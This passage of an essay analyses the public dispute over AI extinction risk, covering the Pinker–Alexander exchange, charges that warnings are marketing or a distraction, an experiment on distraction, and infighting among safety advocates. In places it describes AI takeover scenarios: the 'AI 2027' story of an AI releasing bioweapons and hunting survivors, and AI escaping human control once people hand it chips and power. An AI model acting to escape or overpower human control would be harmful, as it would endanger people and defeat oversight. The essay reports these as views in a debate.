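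The remark about membership is guilt by association, but the complaint about piling one doubtful assumption on another is a real argument. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for losing control of AI (ability, tendency and deployment). If someone gives each condition a 60 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. At 20 per cent each, it is 0.8 per cent. Pinker is right that every added assumption lowers the result, but a short chain of fairly likely steps still gives a figure close to Alexander's, so a critic has to say which step he doubts and by how much. Adding up several separate routes to the same disaster would also raise the total.

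Pinker continued to discuss the subject privately with people who were open to his view. The political writer Richard Hanania published one such email exchange, which followed Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania says these conversations shifted his views quite a bit. He also admits that he happened to know "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive", Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, before he started looking into the question. That does not make either of them wrong, but Hanania's shift is weaker evidence for their position than if he had also known two people worried about AI risk equally well.

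### The challenge of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". He said the next step was for Pinker to defend his position in public against someone who would push back, and he offered to meet him anywhere at any time.

The demand was slightly unfair to Pinker's record. He had already argued about AI risk on a Future of Life Institute podcast with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist prominent among those concerned about it, and Alexander himself had taken part in the 2022 email discussion. But Pinker had not faced such an opponent on stage in front of voters.

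Alexander explained his anger in a second post. He accused Pinker of telling the public, or boosting others who told it, that people who fear AI do so because they are male, are untrustworthy because of their unconventional lifestyles, do not care about nearer harms, are paranoid, and should be laughed out of the room. He called these dirty attacks. If his description is right, most of them are dismissive rhetoric, and the one about lifestyles repeats the "weirdo argument".

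The charge about maleness is easier to examine than the others. *Enlightenment Now* contains a joke that the world already has an advanced form of intelligence without the urge to conquer, namely women, and Pinker repeated the line about alpha males in 2022. Alexander may have had these in mind. The joke is a fair counterexample because it shows that intelligence can exist without aggression. It becomes dismissive when someone uses it to explain why some men worry about AI, and Pinker's wording allows both readings.

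Alexander's phrase "to say, or to boost other people saying" covers two different acts. Reposting a column does not commit a person to every line in it. But a famous scientist who passes on an insult brings it to people who would not otherwise have seen it, and he seems to bear some responsibility for that.

### Pinker declines, and apologises

Pinker replied six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he says he chooses to delope, a duellist's term for firing into the ground to end the matter without bloodshed. He apologises for "any inadvertent offence", calls Alexander's brilliance enviable and his integrity inspiring, and says he has never publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him paranoid. He stands by "preposterous" but applies it only to the scenarios, such as the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and uses human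 bodies as raw material. He says rationalists ought to agree that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person.

That distinction is sound, and by that standard "preposterous" is blunt disagreement. But it does not fully answer Alexander's complaint. Alexander had written "us", meaning people concerned about AI risk as a group, and Pinker replied that he had never insulted Alexander. The 2023 passage, with its aside about membership, is about a group. Pinker also tells Alexander in his letter that he is taking criticisms of a theory "personally" and writing as though he were avenging a series of intolerable affronts. Pinker says this very kindly, but he still attributes the complaint to Alexander's feelings.

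The letter then makes four arguments about AI, which Pinker regards as his main contribution to the debate. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker also admitted in the letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He claimed that many of the people driving the race to release these products came from his opponents' own community, which had been warning about it. He said he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and that careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control would do more to address them than stories of doom.

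These are substantial concessions. Pinker had dismissed the paperclip machine, but about two months after the attack on Hugging Face he counted unconstrained agents among the real dangers. He is now fairly close to people worried about existential risk on whether AI systems can get out of hand, though he still disagrees with them about how bad it could get.

### Do staged debates seek truth?

Pinker gave several reasons for not wanting a formal debate. Such debates, he wrote, reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward "zingers and gotchas" and engage the psychology of dominance, and the choice of audience biases the vote. He had taken part in only one, when he and the writer Matt Ridley argued against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker says he has no hard feelings and mentions that his side won. He also thought that if he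 and Alexander were going to bet, they should bet on verifiable predictions rather than on how many listeners each could persuade.

In his answer of 6 October, Alexander agreed that in-person debates are confrontational and bad for seeking truth, but said he had not proposed one for that purpose. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him, ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence and watch him squirm. He had also mentioned in September that he had never debated in public, so he was offering to face Pinker, a far more experienced speaker, in a setting Pinker knew better.

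The joke has a serious point, that live debate can hold people to account. A writer can skip the objection he finds hardest in an essay and few readers will notice, but an opponent on stage can raise it again. A practised speaker can dodge it again just as easily, though, and the audience may remember only who seemed calmer. Pinker objects mostly to the vote and the spectacle, so his objections hardly apply to a recorded conversation without a vote, like the one he had with Russell, or to an exchange of letters, which is what he and Alexander ended up with.

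Other people were more interested in Pinker's refusal to debate than in his reasons. Alexander wrote that podcasters, debating societies and influencers had flooded his inbox with offers to host, and that he felt a little bad about unintentionally harassing Pinker. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists one segment on the dispute, another called "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" and a third on Pinker and instrumental convergence. Nobody owes a debate to everyone who asks, but someone who repeatedly tells a large public that a fear is preposterous takes on some duty to answer the best-informed people who hold it. Pinker met at least part of that duty when he published his reasons for refusing and then his arguments.

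Liron Shapira, by his own account, also received a refusal that autumn, from Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017. Someone who declines an invitation may have no answer, no time, or a low opinion of the host, and the disappointed host is not the best judge of which. Readers can at least examine Pinker's reasons in his own words.

### Alexander's answer: intelligence and Pinker's record

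Alexander promised to deal with Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards. Pinker's first argument was that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity, extrapolated from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He held that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited to what it can learn through observation and experiment.

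Alexander begins his reply by comparing OpenAI's GPT models. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still, and thinks the series will surpass human beings at some point. His argument doesn't depend on a deeper theory of intelligence.

He also gives evidence that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. He finishes with a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that machines can never be larger than humans, since every object is big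 in some ways and small in others. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He says words like "bigger" and "smarter" are clear in extreme cases even though they are vague in close ones.

This is a strong answer to the claim that nobody can rank minds, but a weaker answer to the other half of Pinker's argument. The 80 per cent figure describes how existing models differ from each other on tests that people wrote for them. Larger models with more training would tend to do better on all the tests, which is enough to produce a common factor. The figure does not measure how much a very high score would help a machine that had to run slow experiments, build things or predict what a government will do.

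Alexander also shifts the burden of proof. He grants that progress must level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for putting the ceiling at any particular level, such as just below human ability. This is a fair objection to someone who claims to know where the ceiling is, but it doesn't refute a sceptic who claims only that the ceiling is unknown. That sceptic can add that the level at which a machine could defeat humanity is also unknown.

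In the letter, Alexander spends almost as much effort on Pinker's past statements. He says that at each stage Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. Alexander dates the first such statement to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. In the 2022 discussion, Alexander predicted that larger models would get over such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the day could not work out that a person alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

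This list is better evidence about Pinker's judgement than most lists of an opponent's errors. The statements are his own, they point in the same direction, and he has since admitted that he underestimated language models. They are still limited evidence, because he attached no probabilities to them and they look like one opinion repeated in three different years. The last one isn't clearly wrong, since a model can learn to handle the afternoon question without improving exponentially, and whether progress counts as exponential depends on the scale used. Pinker could also be right that AI will not exterminate anyone even if he is mistaken about how quickly it improves.

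Alexander's remarks on Pinker's character are brief and harsh. He calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says he would enjoy seeing Pinker try to reconcile it with his standing as one of America's top public intellectuals. In 2019, Alexander had told readers not to ask whether Pinker deserved respect. He could reply that he was then advising people on how to use a thinker's ideas, and was now criticising how a thinker treats other people in front of a large audience. The two positions are compatible, but readers of the October letter would still have done quite well to follow the earlier advice, since most of what they could learn from the letter concerns trophies, rats and cruise ships, and none of that depends on Pinker's honour.

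### Pinker's essay of 23 November

Pinker titles the first part of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* "Really? Really?", after his opponent's heckle, and opens it with a quotation from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, an AI releases biological weapons in the major cities in mid-2030, and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker then reports that Alexander puts the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three, higher odds than a prediction market gave Marco Rubio of winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

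All this is a claim about the opponent's record, like Alexander's list of failed predictions, and Pinker documents it carefully. He says that the massacre belongs to the "race" ending, one of several in the scenario, and that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. One sentence is misleading, though. He writes that Alexander has given no dates, but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year. A hurried reader will think this means the most likely year for the end of the world. The authors meant the year AI would become as capable as humans across the board, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the deaths three years later.

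Pinker's essay is friendly in tone. He calls Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire" and takes his title from a cheerful Tom Lehrer song about nuclear war. Some of his language is rougher, though. The literary scholar Hollis Robbins, who scored the two pieces like a boxing match in Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as calling Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points".

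The jibe would suit Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent better, since Alexander gives round figures, but there is an argument in it. Alexander's estimate has been variously reported as one in three, 20 per cent and 25 to 30 per cent. He may have had reasons for each change, but someone who sees only the numbers cannot tell whether he changed them because of evidence or mood. Publishing the evidence behind each revision would solve this problem and let critics argue about that evidence. If they gave up numbers, Pinker and Alexander would be left with words like "unlikely", which they could both use while meaning very different things.

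Both men seem to have been least restrained about whether an AI system can suffer. According to Robbins, Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". Alexander points to a "pain vector" inside a model and compares sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. He is arguing that confident experts have been wrong before about who feels pain, but he is also likening Pinker to people who cut open conscious babies. Calling the concern "depraved" is not an argument, though Pinker may have given one nearby.

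### How much they agree on

Robbins writes in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, who admired human reason and had a low opinion of governments. Her Rand scores the exchange two and a half points to one in Pinker's favor and complains that both men have wasted their readers' time. She says they agree that the machine is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and differ only about what kind of thing it is. She adds that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are arguing about.

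The score is a joke, and Rand mostly gives the points to whoever agrees with her. The verdict about agreement is partly right and helpful. Pinker wants oversight, liability and human control, and he worries about agents that lack proper restraints. Alexander wants better safety research and, as IT之家 reports, an international agreement to slow AI down. A government could adopt much of what both men want in one law.

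But Robbins makes them sound closer than they are. By her own account, Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which safety research proves adequate and one in which humanity permanently bans minds smarter than its own. So he does not share Pinker's view that a ban is out of the question. He also wants limits on computing power that would bind companies even if their products had never harmed anyone.

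Robbins identifies what looks like a real crux more clearly than either man's rhetoric does. AI runs on chips that people make and electricity that people generate. Pinker regards that dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander thinks people will hand control to AI. Onlookers can watch how much of the work of making chips and running power stations companies give to AI systems, and whether anyone keeps the ability to take it back. If companies automated nearly all of it within a few years, the dependence Pinker relies on would offer much less protection. If people kept firm control while the models became far more capable, that would count against Alexander's view.

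### Did the sharp tone help?

Pinker and Alexander each answered a somewhat exaggerated version of the other's argument. Pinker wrote that doom scenarios rest on a belief in "perfect omniscience", but Alexander's argument requires only a machine more intelligent than people. Alexander's parody of the oversized machine applies to the claim that minds cannot be ranked, but not to Pinker's claim that even the best mind has to wait for evidence. Neither distortion is severe, and an attentive reader could correct both.

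Pinker and Alexander did answer arguments, and in more detail than most people in the dispute. Both also revised their positions. Pinker's admissions about language models and reckless companies are the clearest case, and Alexander gave up any claim that a debate on stage would have been a good way to find the truth. Alexander also conceded that present systems are "spiky", meaning better than humans at some things and worse at others, which is much of what Pinker had said about mechanisms, though he denied that this would last. Eight years after the chapter, they were still writing to each other at length.

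The insults mainly supplied the occasion for the public exchange. The two men had exchanged emails in the polite years, whereas the challenge led to three long public texts in about two months, and Pinker made his concessions straight after Alexander lost his temper. But the best material in Alexander's letter, on benchmarks and failed predictions, would read equally well without the duel, and he had made much the same case in 2022. The tone also left less room for substance. Pinker's letter takes about eight minutes to read, and he devotes a good part of it to honour, hair, who said what about whom, and whether he insulted Alexander, when he could have explained instrumental convergence or why he thinks it fails.

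Other events could also explain the timing. By September 2026, people knew about the attack on Hugging Face, and the models had learned to do most of the things that Pinker had doubted. A careful writer would have had reason to revise his view that month however Alexander had addressed him, so we can't know whether a courteous invitation would have had the same effect as the challenge. Pinker and Alexander are also unrepresentative of the people who get called paranoid or foolish. Each has a large readership, a secure reputation and a place to publish a reply of any length. A graduate student who received the same treatment from either of them might well have stopped writing about AI, leaving no open letter to study.

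## Accusations of bad faith: marketing, distraction and selling out

Steven Pinker described Scott Alexander's percentages as moods, but he also called Alexander's integrity inspiring. Others in the dispute directly attack their opponents' motives. They say that people who warn of extinction are advertising AI, that the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI does now, or that those who claim to fear AI have sold out to the companies building it. Sceptics face similar accusations about money and about refusing to read.

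### Warnings as marketing

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but admit to fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two colleagues who were staying at the company backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees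 tended to be more worried.

The journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, called predictions of human extinction from AI "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation, "based on literally nothing". Her subtitle refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". She was answering readers who reasonably asked what an industry gains by saying that it is working towards human extinction. She introduces Coxon less fairly, saying he reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or at most a few months, and leaving out his time at OpenAI.

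*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways a company could gain from talk of extinction. Such talk makes its product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It can also leave regulators less time for copyright and surveillance. Executives can present themselves as the only people able to help, and can ask for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Newspapers gain too, because frightening stories sell. But Bristow and colleagues say that well-meaning people can serve corporate interests without intending to, so they are not accusing anyone of lying.

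In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball goes further. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this account, Coxon may be sincere and still be repeating the company's story. Ball also complains that journalists treat the people who build AI as the authorities on what it will do. This is a fair complaint, because training a model is a different skill from forecasting. His history is weaker. He mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, but neither man was selling a chatbot, so the industry may have spread a story that already existed.

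Alex Kantrowitz replies in Big Technology that the warnings do the opposite of what marketing should, because they invite pauses just when the companies need growth. If this is marketing, he writes, "it's a massive failure". Politicians did react quickly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a law to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister wanted a treaty on superintelligence.

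It is harder to say how much any of this harmed the companies. Americans had already turned against data centres in February and March 2026, half a year before Coxon's post, and local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter. Electricity bills were a large part of the reason. Kantrowitz also thought the episode could hurt the two labs' plans to sell shares to the public, but that was a forecast. His argument also works only if the companies could foresee the harm, since an advertising campaign that fails is still advertising.

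Coxon's own finances are easier to examine. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked long enough to keep their shares. Leaving before his shares vested is good evidence of sincerity, because a warning counts for more when it may harm the person giving it. The evidence is incomplete, since he still holds shares in OpenAI and whistleblowers can build careers on their disclosures. Accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would not normally raise the value of its shares, but it could help a whistleblower get a book deal.

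The size of his audience doesn't show whether he was acting in good faith. His post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. If the industry could reliably cause panic, those two posts would probably have spread much further. Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had prepared the public. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the lawyer Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", which can spread true beliefs as easily as false ones because a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it.

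The best way to tell which of the two readings is right would be to compare what executives say in public with what they say to each other. If the warnings are a sales pitch, the executives should be calmer in private. Coxon says they are more frightened. Axios' reporters say much the same of the dozens of insiders they had talked to over several months, though a conversation with a reporter is not very private. Internal emails would be far better evidence. Documents of that kind exposed the tobacco companies.

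The content of the warnings is of only limited help in judging whether they are marketing. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", since present models are not intelligent enough. Saying so is a poor way to sell those models. But he had also predicted systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight", which could appeal to investors, who pay for future models.

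In July 2026 over 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. A suspicious reader will say that the leading companies want to stop the race while they are ahead. Lobbying records could help check this by showing which rules the companies support once there is a bill to vote on. A limit on the largest training runs would hurt the leading companies most, whereas an expensive licence would mainly hurt their smaller competitors. If a company asked for the limit in speeches but lobbied against it in committee, that would be strong evidence for Tenbarge's reading.

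### The pause letter and the charge of distraction

Tenbarge also says that while the companies push talk of apocalypse, the rest of us suffer from AI pollution, disinformation and fake nude images. This complaint became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The first work it cited as evidence that AI could pose profound risks was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of large language models.

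Gebru and her co-authors on that paper replied angrily through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she founded. DAIR (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. It called longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now, a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. The harms it listed were the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

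DAIR claimed that the letter addressed none of these harms. DAIR was wrong about synthetic media, since the letter warned of machines flooding information channels with propaganda and called for the watermarks that DAIR had just praised. The letter also said that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", a line DAIR quoted with approval. DAIR was right that the letter did not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

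Some critics questioned motives. DAIR described academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's story about AI "benefits the supporters of FLI", and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Discounting the letter because of Musk's money would also mean discounting Mitchell's criticism a little, since she was then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, an AI company.

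The Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that bias, misinformation and damage to workers also deserved attention, that these and the risks it had warned about were "not mutually exclusive challenges", and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act. It also admitted that it might be wrong about how soon very capable AI would come. The reply is civil, but it doesn't answer the critics' main worry, which is that two problems can both be real and still compete for the same reporters, grants and hours in parliament.

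In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* also told people, in an editorial, to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risks in public, quotes the editorial's conclusion that serious discussion of "actual risks" is constructive and "fearmongering narratives" are not. Using "actual" this way presupposes that extinction is not an actual risk, which is the point in dispute. If AI might cause extinction, that risk is as actual as any other, and an editor who thinks it cannot should say why.

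### How each camp describes its treatment

Bristow and colleagues wrote their paper because they thought the reaction to the pause letter was turning two loose groups into enemies. They call the stereotypes of these groups "Ethics" and "Alignment". In these stereotypes, Ethics people care about bias, inequality and present harms and think the causes are social, while Alignment people care about extinction and think the problem is technical.

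Ethics people complain that Alignment people ignore their expertise and have dismissed their concerns as status-seeking or "pet issues". Some say their careers suffered because they criticised companies that now spend heavily on alignment. They also describe Alignment people as a small circle of highly educated, well-off white men who gloat over their press coverage. Alignment people complain that critics insult them instead of offering arguments, citing terms such as "fetish" and "criti-hype" (criticism that inflates what it criticises) and comparisons with religion. They say that critics trace their work to a corrupt ideology even though the work could stand without it, and that they too have been punished socially and professionally for speaking up.

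Readers cannot check all of this. Bristow and colleagues thanked nobody by name because the subject was so sensitive, and they withheld some references to protect individuals, so some of the worst allegations come without evidence.

They think much of the quarrel comes from one disagreement about how likely AI agents are to escape human control. Alignment people generally expect such agents to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while Ethics people think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This naturally leads to suspicions of bad faith, because someone who finds a danger obviously imaginary will struggle to believe that intelligent people fear it, and will start to look for what they gain. But that breaks Christensen's independence principle, because the accuser is judging his opponents by his own view of the danger.

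The two-camp picture is also too simple. If experts were split into two disciplined camps, a few risks would have been very popular choices in a survey of their concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most over the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8 per cent, only about twice the 12.5 per cent expected if the experts had chosen at random. Concentration of power followed at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent.

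For people who want a better relationship, Bristow and colleagues have five suggestions:

- Governments and other institutions can give different teams responsibility for different risks.
- People from both groups can work together where they already agree, for instance on protection for independent researchers who test AI models.
- Researchers can test disputed claims.
- Individuals can become "surprising validators" who say so when the other side is right. An Ethics researcher might admit that some recent progress in AI is real, and an Alignment researcher might stop quoting p(doom).
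- The public can have a say through assemblies and similar processes.

The charge of distraction is suited to such testing because it is a claim about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the steps it needs. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. A critic must show that hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the hype distracted anyone. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the hype, since it could have excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time.

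### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people, to test whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people worry less about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

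They divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about present harms, such as bias, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

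The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weak in the third. Every group in the third study rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

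The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would be expected to look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance alone. After correction for this, the result just missed significance (P = 0.051). The third study found a difference of +0.11, which was indistinguishable from zero. Its published P value implies that the true effect there probably lay between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

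*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the study as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The writer was annoyed that Hoes had used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when announcing the study on social media, but pointed out that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result. Hoes concluded more cautiously, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

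Her caution is right, because a participant can give every danger a nine on a rating scale, while a minister with a single bill to introduce has to choose. Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

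There is only a rough record from 2023 of whether warnings about extinction drew attention and money away from other harms of AI. Critics of the warnings can cite the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected with existential risk. Defenders can cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which was issued in October, five months after the extinction statement, and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. They can also cite the Ford Foundation's August grant of $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. To tell whether the warnings diverted anything, we would have to estimate what the two governments and the foundation would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

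### Accusations among the concerned

People who fear extinction also accuse each other, sometimes more harshly than they accuse sceptics. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. On Shapira's programme, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she named people she thinks have betrayed the cause. One is Joe Carlsmith, whose 2022 report on power-seeking AI was cited in the pause letter and who later joined Anthropic. She said she had called him a sellout, and added, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She also insulted Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, calling her one of the most egocentric people ever.

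Elmore compares AI to a speeding train without brakes and asks why anyone would discuss where it should go before stopping it. She believes the decision belongs to elected governments, and that people who want to keep it among technical experts are taking it from everyone else. She also offers a theory of motive, that people with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI partly hope their company will win. Liron Shapira, a member of her group, objected to her psychoanalysing people but credited her with raising uncomfortable truths, and she made a case against him too.

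The word "sellout" combines several claims that should be judged separately. Carlsmith did join Anthropic. Whether his work there makes catastrophe more likely depends on what the company would do without people like him, which is hard to know. His choice of employer alone does not show whether he joined for money. Coxon, who had more reason than most to be bitter, described his former colleagues as people who understood the stakes and thought nobody else would act responsibly. He considered their gamble hubristic but did not say they were pretending.

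In 2026, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, accused effective altruists on X of being too strategic in what they say. He said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a cluster of people around the funder Open Philanthropy play down their fears to look respectable and gain influence. He said they also demand proof from anyone who thinks AI cannot be made safe, while assuming without proof that governments cannot agree to stop it. Bensinger thought this did damage even when it worked, because the public depends on experts to blurt out what they think.

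Alexander replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put his p(doom) at 50 per cent and said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI. Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Alexander argued that they do not believe every plan except a pause is hopeless, which is why they do not say so. He also defended careful phrasing, since readers had told him he had persuaded them to take the risk seriously after MIRI had put them off.

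Up to this point Alexander's answer was good, and anyone could look up the evidence he gave. He then made accusations of his own, saying that MIRI had helped to start the race by introducing DeepMind to its funders and exciting Silicon Valley about superintelligence, and that it was now sabotaging every strategy but its own. Another participant, who knew the Open Philanthropy staff, disagreed with both men. He thought that some of Bensinger's description fitted Anthropic's leaders but almost none of it fitted Open Philanthropy's staff, and that Alexander blamed MIRI for far too much. Bensinger would have been easier to answer, and perhaps more persuasive, if he had said which people he meant and quoted them.

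Bensinger's complaint also contradicts Tenbarge's. She thinks the companies exaggerate the danger to make money, while he thinks Amodei and others understate it to keep their influence. An executive might do both at different times, but not in the same statement. If an executive turned out to be more alarmed in internal messages than in press interviews, Bensinger would be right about him and Tenbarge would be wrong.

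### Accusations against sceptics

Sceptics are accused of holding their views for money. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, tried to "decode" the motives of every faction. Schneier and Sanders wrote that some people who describe AI as a race with China have "a simple motivation: money", and that some startup investors were fighting regulation. They linked people worried about extinction to the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and to Musk's reported views on who should have children. A reader commented that this looked like an attempt to discredit the concern by association. Schneier and Sanders agreed with the critics of AI's present harms, and described them as "often motivated by insight" into what it is like to suffer from biased algorithms. The essay attributes its opponents' views to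 money or ideology and its allies' views to insight, which should make readers suspicious even if each description is partly true.

Elmore accused sceptics of bad faith too. Shapira's programme has a segment on the "bad faith" of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarm who writes as Dr. Techlash, and another on Dean Ball, whom it lists under OpenAI. When Shapira mentioned Elmore's arguments with Ball, she said that "the emperor knows he's not wearing clothes", apparently meaning that Ball knows better than he admits. It is fair to mention Ball's employer when he gives his opinion on AI policy, but who employs him does not show that he secretly believes something else.

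The other common charge is that sceptics refuse to read the arguments. Pinker's critics said this about instrumental convergence, and Bristow and colleagues report it as a general complaint about Ethics people. It is one of the easier accusations to test. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked respondents what they found most implausible or problematic in a reading. A sceptic who can answer that in detail has plainly read it, but accusers have a good case against someone who keeps dismissing a text he refuses to read.

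### Which accusations could be checked

Nearly all these charges come in one form that evidence could refute and another that would survive anything the accused might do.

| Accusation | What could count against it | The form nothing could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings are marketing | Private messages as alarmed as public ones; support for rules that hurt the company | The companies have come to believe their own advertising |
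| Warnings distract | Budgets, laws and coverage of present harms that hold steady or grow | Present harms would have received still more attention otherwise |
| Safety staff have sold out | Public criticism of the employer; evidence that their work slows dangerous projects | Nobody serious would work there |
| Effective altruists hide their fears | Public estimates that match private ones | They hide them from their friends as well |
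| Sceptics are paid | The same views before the money came, or without it | They hope to be paid later |
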